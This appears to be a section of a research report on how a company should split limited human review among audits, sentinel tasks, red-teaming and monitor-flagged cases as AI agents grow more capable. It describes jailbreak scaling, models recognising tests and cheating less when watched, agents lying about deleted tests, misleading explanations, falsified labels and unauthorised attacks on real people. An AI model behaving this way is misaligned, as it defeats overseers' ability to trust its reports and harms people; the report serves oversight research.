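They fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to the images with known answers. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = \ln 3$, for example, the odds triple and an average answer of 30% becomes 56%. When 20% of the known images were cancerous, combining nine yes-or-no answers missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Combining nine probabilities, with corrections for each person and then for the group, missed about 9%, with false alarms around 3%. However, correcting only each person's answers, and not the group's, raised individual misses to around 60%. With nine opinions per case, the coding company's 1,000 reviews would cover only 111 actions.

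### Sentinel tasks and effort

Reviewers may have little reason to try hard when checking an AI that is nearly always right. Yin, Su and Li (2026) model this in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, where a reviewer chooses an effort level $e$ between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, the AI is wrong with probability $p$, the reviewer corrects a wrong answer with probability $e$, and the effort lowers the reviewer's payoff by $e^2/2$.

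Suppose the company pays $R$ for each correct final answer. The marginal effect of effort on expected pay is $Rp$ and its marginal cost is $e$, so the reviewer chooses $e = Rp$. With $p = 0.345\%$, $R$ must be about 145 to get an effort of 0.5. If the AI becomes ten times as reliable, $R$ must be ten times as large to get the same effort. Yin and colleagues prove that under any payment scheme that depends only on accuracy, the cost of maintaining a given level of effort grows without limit as AI errors become rarer.

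Their solution is the *sentinel task*, in which the program deliberately gives the reviewer a wrong AI answer and pays a bonus for correcting it. If a share $\rho$ of tasks are sentinels and the bonus is $b$, the reviewer chooses

$$e = \rho b,$$

however reliable the AI is. Making 5% of tasks sentinels with a bonus of 10 produces an effort of 0.5, at an average cost of only 0.25 per task on top of the basic pay. Reviewers must not be able to tell which tasks are sentinels, or they will save their effort for those.

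The company must leave sentinels out of its failure-rate estimate and allow for the failures that reviewers still miss. If an action has probability $\pi$ of selection and a reviewer recognises a failure with probability $q$, each real failure found counts as

$$\frac{1}{(1-\rho)\,\pi\,q}$$

failures. With $\pi = 1/1{,}000$, $\rho = 5\%$ and $q = 60\%$, that is about 1,754 failures instead of the 1,000 in ordinary Horvitz-Thompson weighting. More sentinels buy more effort but leave fewer real labels. If the basic pay is 1 per task and the bonus is 10, the formula for the best share gives about 9%.

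In tests on survey and protein data, the method needed roughly 70% to 80% less budget than the alternatives to produce an equally precise estimate. But these tests simulated human effort with a formula, so the savings depend on people responding to bonuses as the model assumes. Evidence from people suggests that rewards have a more modest effect. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards helped people detect rare targets, but that a target's frequency affected performance more than its reward. Planted cases may therefore help reviewers more by making failures seem common than by offering a bonus.

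### When to look and when to ask

A company can choose when to review a long agent run, as well as whether to. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model trace the errors in 95 failed runs. The typical error entered 18% of the way through the run, but its effect became visible much later. In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but usually no agent acted on it. An early review could therefore have prevented much of the wasted work.

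Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, work out the best times for a fixed number of reviews. They assume the agent drifts further from what the person wants with each stage since the last review, and each review removes a fixed share of the accumulated error. If all reviews take the same time, they should be almost evenly spaced. But a later review covers a longer draft and so takes more time. When review time rises with the stage, the best schedule starts early and the gaps between reviews never shrink.

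In one version of the model, the error variance grows by one unit per stage, a review removes half of it, and reviewing at stage $s$ costs $s$ units. For ten stages and three reviews, the best times to review are after stages 1, 3 and 7. If the cost rises steeply enough, all three reviews should come at the start.

Luo and Ding tested six schedules on two tasks, with AI models playing both the human reviewer and the judge of quality.

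| Stages reviewed | Review cost, web page | Quality, web page | Quality, research summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.36 | 3.93 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 6 | 6.21 | 4.86 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 10 | 7.74 | 4.94 |
| 1, 4, 9 | 14 | 7.04 | 5.06 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 15 | 7.56 | 5.01 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 24 | 6.58 | 5.05 |

Late reviews cost the most and brought no clear gain in quality. The evidence for widening the gaps between reviews is weaker. For web pages, the schedule 1, 3, 6 scored only slightly higher than the nearly even 2, 5, 8, which did better than 1, 4, 9. The theory also concerns misunderstandings about what the person wants. An early reviewer would miss an agent deleting a difficult test at the end of a run, so the company still needs to check some finished work.

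Agents can also request help themselves, through uncertainty-seeking queries that use the same human time as the others. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model several agents that share one person. Each agent lacks a piece of information, which it can search for in old records or request from the person, and it may have other work to do in the meantime. Each failed search makes further searching less worthwhile. If the records have a 60% chance of containing the answer and each search would find it half the time when it is there, the chance of success falls from 30% on the first search to 21% on the second and 14% on the third.

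An agent with other work to do should sometimes ask a person sooner, because it can keep working while it waits. In one example, the chance that the person has to answer rises from 50% to 75% when the agent has one more unit of other work. A company that judges its agents by how seldom they interrupt people could therefore make them less efficient.

The best question to answer next also depends on the whole queue. In another example, task A is urgent but has a 75% chance of being resolved without help, while task B is less urgent and has only a 10% chance. If only these two are waiting, the reviewer should answer A first. If a third task arrives that can't be resolved without help, the reviewer should answer B first, because A will probably be resolved without help, leaving the reviewer free for the third task. Most acquisition functions score each task separately, and no such score can produce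 the right order in both situations.

Wang and colleagues' method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. If the person is available half the time and neither of two tasks can proceed without an answer, the second one answered waits an extra two periods on average. Across 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the method's average cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of three standard rules for when to ask. The model assumes that the person's answers are always correct, so it leaves out fatigue and lack of expertise. It also assumes that the agent recognises what it doesn't know, but an agent that confidently misreports a deleted test would not ask about it.

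## How the best split changes as models grow more capable

The splits worked out so far assume a fixed coding agent, but the company will probably replace its agent with a more capable model every few months. The new model may fail less often, resist attacks better, make more of the same mistakes as the monitors, or behave differently when it notices a test. Researchers have studied these changes separately, but nobody seems to have measured the best split of human reviews across model sizes or generations. Every claim about how the split shifts is therefore inferred from those separate studies.

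### Rarer failures

Suppose successive versions of the agent fail in 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% of their actions. Among the 1,000 actions with the highest scores on the company's risk score each week, failures are twenty times as common as among the agent's actions overall.

| Failure rate | Expected finds, 1,000 random reviews | Expected finds, 1,000 highest-risk actions | Chance that the random reviews find nothing |
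|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 200 | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 20 | 37% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 2 | 90% |

The targeted queue finds twenty times as many failures as random reviews in every row, but the best split still changes with the failure rate because the first few examples of a failure are worth the most. At a 1% failure rate, random reviews find ten failures a week, enough to keep engineers busy, and many of the 200 in the targeted queue would be repeats. At 0.01%, random reviews find one failure every ten weeks, so the company has to rely on targeted queries to discover failures, perhaps along with the forecasts that Jones and colleagues make for failures too rare to appear in a test.

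Random reviews are still needed for measurement. By the rule of three, a random sample of 1,000 actions with no failures gives the same 0.3% upper limit on the failure rate for every version of the agent. The sample can't distinguish a 0.1% failure rate from a 0.01% one, but it would reveal a bad update. If a new version failed in 1% of its actions, reviewers would find about ten failures in a week of random audits, after months of finding almost none. The targeted queue is much less reliable for detecting changes in the failure rate. If the number of failures found there drops from 20 a week to 2, the agent may have become ten times as reliable, or it may be failing as often as before in ways that the score misses.

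The twentyfold advantage is also unlikely to last, because developers train the agent on the failures they find. Suppose 0.9% of actions are failures of kinds the score can detect and 0.1% are failures of other kinds. The targeted queue finds about 180 failures of the detectable kinds each week, and 1,000 random reviews find ten failures in total. If training then removes nine tenths of the failures of detectable kinds, the targeted queue finds 18 a week and the random reviews find 1.9. The advantage falls from a factor of 18 to about 9.5, and more than half of the remaining failures are of kinds the score can't detect. If training cut the failures of detectable kinds to about 0.005% of actions, random reviews would find as many failures as the targeted queue.

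Recent test results loosely fit this pattern. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A critical post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, lists failures that outside testers still found in Astra. In simulations by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, Astra took malicious actions as much as 12% of the time when the limits on internet access were ambiguous. Apollo Research, a testing organisation, found that it falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs of a simulated research task.

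The post argues that OpenAI is removing symptoms one at a time without fixing the underlying problem. The tests are too different to establish that, since a model can improve overall and still fail somewhere new. But a score of zero on a test that the developer designed is little evidence about other failures, some of which are very hard to detect. A tester would need about 1,760 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing, at least once, a failure that occurs in 0.17% of runs.

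### Human attackers against stronger targets

Red-teamers may have less success against models more capable than themselves. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, using *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. They fine-tuned 22 open models on about 1,500 harmful examples, so that the models would agree to attack, and tried them against 29 target models in more than 600 pairings. The attackers used four methods that imitate human red-teamers, for example by role-playing or approaching a harmful request over several turns. They had up to 25 tries at each of 50 requests.

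Panfilov and colleagues measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. An attacker's average success rose almost in a straight line with its score. Against a particular target, success dropped sharply once the target was the more capable of the two. If the attacker scores $a$ and the target scores $t$, the capability gap is

$$\delta = \ln\frac{a}{1-a} - \ln\frac{t}{1-t},$$

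and the share $S$ of requests on which an attack succeeds roughly follows

$$\ln\frac{S}{1-S} = k\delta + b.$$

The median values were $k = 1.73$ and $b = -0.79$. To forecast human red teaming, Panfilov and colleagues assumed that the red teamer would score 89.8% on the exam. Their formula gives these predictions.

| Target's score | Requests on which the person succeeds | Requests attacked per success |
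|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 1.6 |
| 89.8% | 31% | 3.2 |
| 95% | 11% | 9.3 |
| 98% | 2.3% | 44 |

If the company's engineers faced this curve, each adversarial find would take them about fourteen times as many hours against a target at 98% as against one at their own level. Under the equal-marginal-value rule, they would then move most of their hours to other query strategies.

There are good reasons to doubt that the decline would be so steep. The study had no human attackers, and its human score is an assumption. Panfilov and colleagues point out that people keep learning and reuse tricks that worked on earlier requests, which their four attack methods don't do. The forecast is also very sensitive when the target's exam score is high. Raising that score from 98% to 99% cuts the predicted success rate from 2.3% to 0.7%, though a one-point difference on a multiple-choice test may mean very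 little.

Safety training also affects how hard a model is to break, apart from its capability. Four early Llama models from Meta were much harder to break than their exam scores predicted, but later Llama models returned to the general trend. The early ones may have had unusually strict safety training, since the Llama 2 models were known for refusing harmless requests.

Jailbreaking is also only one kind of adversarial query. An engineer who builds a repository with one unconvertible test doesn't have to persuade the agent of anything, because the task itself creates an incentive to lie. A more capable agent could lie as readily as a weaker one. It might convert more of the tests honestly, so the engineer would have to find harder ones, but that wouldn't require outwitting the agent.

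### AI attackers and human judges

An AI attacker can improve along with its target. If both have the same exam score, the gap is zero and the median curve predicts that the attacker will succeed on 31% of requests, however capable the two become. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that automated red teaming will become the main tool as manual attacks get harder.

The attacking model needs some way to rank its attempts, because people can't read all of them. Panfilov and colleagues tested judges of different strengths with the same two attackers. The choice of judge barely affected whether at least one of the 25 attempts at a request succeeded, but the attempt ranked first succeeded more often when the judge was stronger. A company with 1,000 reviews a week can't review every attempt and has to rely on the judge's ranking, so a good judge is worth paying for.

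People should probably keep some time for inventing attacks, because several tricks that work on many models, such as asking about a harmful act in the past tense, came from people, and automated methods don't readily produce them. Some automated methods find effective attacks that people miss, ones that look like nonsense.

Judging the finds can also become harder. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) describes running Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that tempt a model to cheat. It appeared to cheat on almost none. The automatic graders flagged some runs, but after skimming the model's explanations, peralice suspected the graders were faulty. A closer look showed that the graders were right. The numbers in the model's explanations differed slightly from those in its code, and the difference changed what the solutions did.

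A hurried reviewer would have recorded those runs as false alarms. A more capable agent can explain bad work more convincingly, which in the allocation rule can lower $r_k$, the chance of a correct verdict, or raise $t_k$, the minutes a review takes. AI search saves the time people spend on attacking, but they may have to spend some of it on extra checking.

### Models that recognise tests

An artificial query is useful as evidence about ordinary work only if the agent treats it like ordinary work. Several reports from 2026 suggest that newer models notice tests more often. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the system card OpenAI released with GPT-6.2 Astra included more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated. Anthropic reported a similar trend for Claude Mythos 5.2. Using interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, its investigators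 found test awareness linked to something the model then did in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

Neither finding shows how much the behaviour changed. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises Anthropic's card for omitting both the direction and the size of the effect, so readers can't tell how much to discount the company's other results.

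The simplest way to measure the effect is to tell the model it is in a test. When peralice added a line to one task saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%. The same line barely changed the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which fell from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and covered only this task, which peralice picked because it had shown the clearest change in earlier experiments. In the post, peralice describes the results as very tentative.

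Even so, the numbers illustrate the problem for the coding company. Let $f$ be the agent's failure rate when it takes a case for real work, $g$ its failure rate when it takes the case for a test, and $d$ the share of artificial cases it recognises. The failure rate that testers see is

$$(1-d)f + dg.$$

Suppose the agent lies in 35% of runs on the trick repositories when it believes the work is real and never lies when it suspects a test. If it recognises none of the repositories as tests, the testers see it lie in 35% of runs. If the next version recognises 80% of them, the testers see a rate of 7%. They would also see 7% if training had removed four fifths of the lying and the agent still recognised none of the repositories. The testers can't distinguish these two cases from the results, although the version that recognises tests lies five times as often in real work as the version trained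 to lie less.

In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. The model was supposed to attack a simulated network, but in nine of 43 runs it took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI (2026) later replayed the scenario and found that newer Claude models attacked less often but more often said they were in a test. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

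Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. A model that draws this conclusion on poor evidence could also draw it about real people, as Mythos 5 did in the original incident. They therefore advise testers to count bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says it is in a simulation.

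Once an agent can recognize tests, adversarial queries such as the trick repository are still useful for finding failures to fix. But a clean run is worth much less as evidence, because the agent may have behaved well only for the test.

Testers can respond by making the tests more realistic. For *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly and colleagues (2026) built a system that produces transcripts of agent work, and none of the models they tested could reliably distinguish these from real use. That study was done in April, before the latest models came out. AISI notes that a sophisticated model might sabotage a task only when it was confident of success, and such tests might not catch this. It wants methods that search hard for failures while keeping the scenarios realistic. These aims conflict, since the most effective trap may also look the most suspicious. The company's engineer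 could reduce the conflict by copying a real conversion job from last month and changing one test, instead of inventing a repository.

As models get better at spotting tests, random audits and replays of real work become more valuable relative to invented cases. When the company draws a random action from last week's log, the agent has already acted, and nothing about the action could have revealed that a person would read it. The agent might still mistake real work for a test, but the audit would then record what it actually did under that belief.

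### Confidence and shared errors

The value of uncertainty-seeking queries depends on the company's monitors, which will presumably improve too. To improve the queue, the monitors have to assign higher probabilities of failure to real failures than to routine work, and better calibration alone isn't enough for that. If an agent fails on 0.345% of its actions, a monitor that assigned every action a 0.345% chance of failure would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't rank one action above another.

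More capable models seem to judge better when the question is well defined. In the jailbreaking study, judges with higher exam scores agreed more closely with a standard grader about which answers were harmful. On vaguer questions, a model's stated confidence can depend on factors irrelevant to the case. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher had preferred. Swapping the order of the proposals shifted models' probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. If a queue sent people the cases closest to 50:50, the order of the text would partly determine which cases they reviewed. Averaging each model's answers over both orders removes the direct effect, but the models with the largest shifts still tended to do worst after this averaging.

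A model's answers about an action can also be a poor guide to whether it will take that action. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Those answers were correct, though, so they could still be useful for monitoring. Before each risky action, a company could ask a separate copy of the model whether the action would harm real people, and send the action to a person if the copy answered yes.

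Shared errors threaten the uncertainty queue more than poor calibration does. Suppose each of five old monitors misses 20% of failures, independently of the others. Only 0.03% of failures get past all five, or about one of the week's 3,450. Their replacements each miss only 5% of failures, but 4% of failures get past all of them.

| | Old monitors | New monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that one monitor misses | 20% | 5% |
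| Failures on which the monitors disagree | 67% | 5% |
| Failures that all five miss | 0.03% | 4% |
| Failures a week that all five miss | 1 | 138 |

Each new monitor is four times as accurate as an old one, yet the number of failures they all miss has risen from one to 138 a week. All the monitors flag most of the other failures, which is an improvement, but reviewing their disagreements would no longer reveal much. The company would need another way to find the 138, such as random audits or monitors with different training.

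The example makes the extreme assumption that the old monitors are independent, so a real company should expect a smaller jump. There is still some reason to expect a change in the same direction. Panfilov and colleagues warn of a growing oversight problem and cite *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025), whose title states its conclusion. *TASTE* contains an example of a shared mistake. Models were instructed not to focus on how well each proposal answered its question, but their explanations showed them doing so in 42% of cases where both proposals answered the same question. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, although Baig and colleagues had only 18 such pairs.

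The limited evidence from preference training is also discouraging for uncertainty-seeking queries. Oh and colleagues found random selection hard to beat, and suggest that what a model learns before preference training leaves less room for clever selection to help. The one benefit they saw, protection against collapse, was much smaller in the stronger of the small models they tested.

### Questions without a measurable answer

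As models take over more of the checking, people's time should go to questions that models answer badly. *TASTE* is an attempt to find some. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 AI-written research proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised the scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with the preference about 77% of the time.

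In August 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and other frontier models scored as low as 41%. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually give between 40% and 60%, so only Fable 5 showed much sign of being able to judge proposals, and even that was weak. General capability didn't help much, since Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both among the best models at long practical tasks, scored near chance. With only 92 pairs, small differences between models mean little. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with the researchers.

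Models do much better when an experiment can settle the question. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems. The model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran them. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same result as the best human expert with less than half the computing, at about a thirtieth of the cost. With only eight tasks, the computing advantage could be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37 times. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found a similar divide in political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading researcher had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

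The coding company could apply this division to its own reviews. A program or a model can check whether the agent deleted a test by looking at the repository. But no record shows whether "clear out whatever looks old" authorised the agent to delete a customer's archive, or which of two new kinds of failure the engineers should fix first. A person should decide those cases even if the monitors are confident about them.

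*TASTE* may exaggerate the gap between people and models. One commenter calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the models wrote little and had no web search, so neither side could give a considered opinion. Fable 5's score did rise from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and it reached 69% on pairs of proposals that answered different questions. The benchmark also measures agreement with researchers, so a model with better judgement than theirs would lose marks where it disagreed with them.

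In the same experiment, the researchers' preferences matched those of other researchers 53% of the time before discussion, barely better than chance. After discussion, they matched 68% of the time when the researchers were strongly confident, but only 49% of the time overall. Discussion therefore seems to have helped only when people ended up strongly confident, which happened in 65 of the 353 comparisons.

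Judgement of this quality takes a lot of reviewer time. If two reviewers each spent ten minutes on a case, including the discussion, the company's 50 hours would cover 150 cases a week. If they were strongly confident as often as the researchers were, only about 28 of those cases would get a verdict that other reviewers would probably share. The company should therefore choose the cases carefully and ask its reviewers how sure they are.

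### Combining the changes

The changes shift the split in different directions, so the net effect depends on their relative sizes. The next table starts with the earlier 3,000-minute budget and its invented values, then adds one change at a time.

| Situation | Uncertainty | Adversarial | Novelty | Typical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier split | 544 | 76 | 19 | 212 |
| Adversarial queries lose half their value | 614 | 22 | 22 | 240 |
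| AI also builds the adversarial cases, so each takes 2 minutes instead of 6 | 566 | 179 | 20 | 221 |
| Uncertainty-seeking queries also lose half their value | 325 | 412 | 46 | 508 |

In the second row, the agent is more capable and resists human attackers or recognises their tests, so the number of adversarial reviews falls by more than two thirds. In the third row, an AI does the attacking and people only judge the results, and the number rises above its first-row level. The last row adds monitors that increasingly make the same mistakes. This raises the number of random audits from 221 to 508, although the audits themselves have not changed.

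These numbers are not forecasts. With square-root returns, the number of reviews depends on the square of the value per minute, so a modest error in one estimate can change the whole split. For example, a company whose red team uses AI attackers might be wrong to halve its adversarial reviews because of the jailbreaking curve.

A direct test would need several generations of one agent, working on the same tasks, with a human verdict on every action. Researchers could then replay different splits on each generation, as Kim and colleagues did with customs records. But the most capable agents would need the most labels. At a failure rate of 0.01%, a collection with 100 failures would contain about a million actions, and labelling them would take the company's reviewers 19 years. Planting failures would take much less work, but the results would only show how well each strategy finds the kinds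 of failure that researchers thought to plant.
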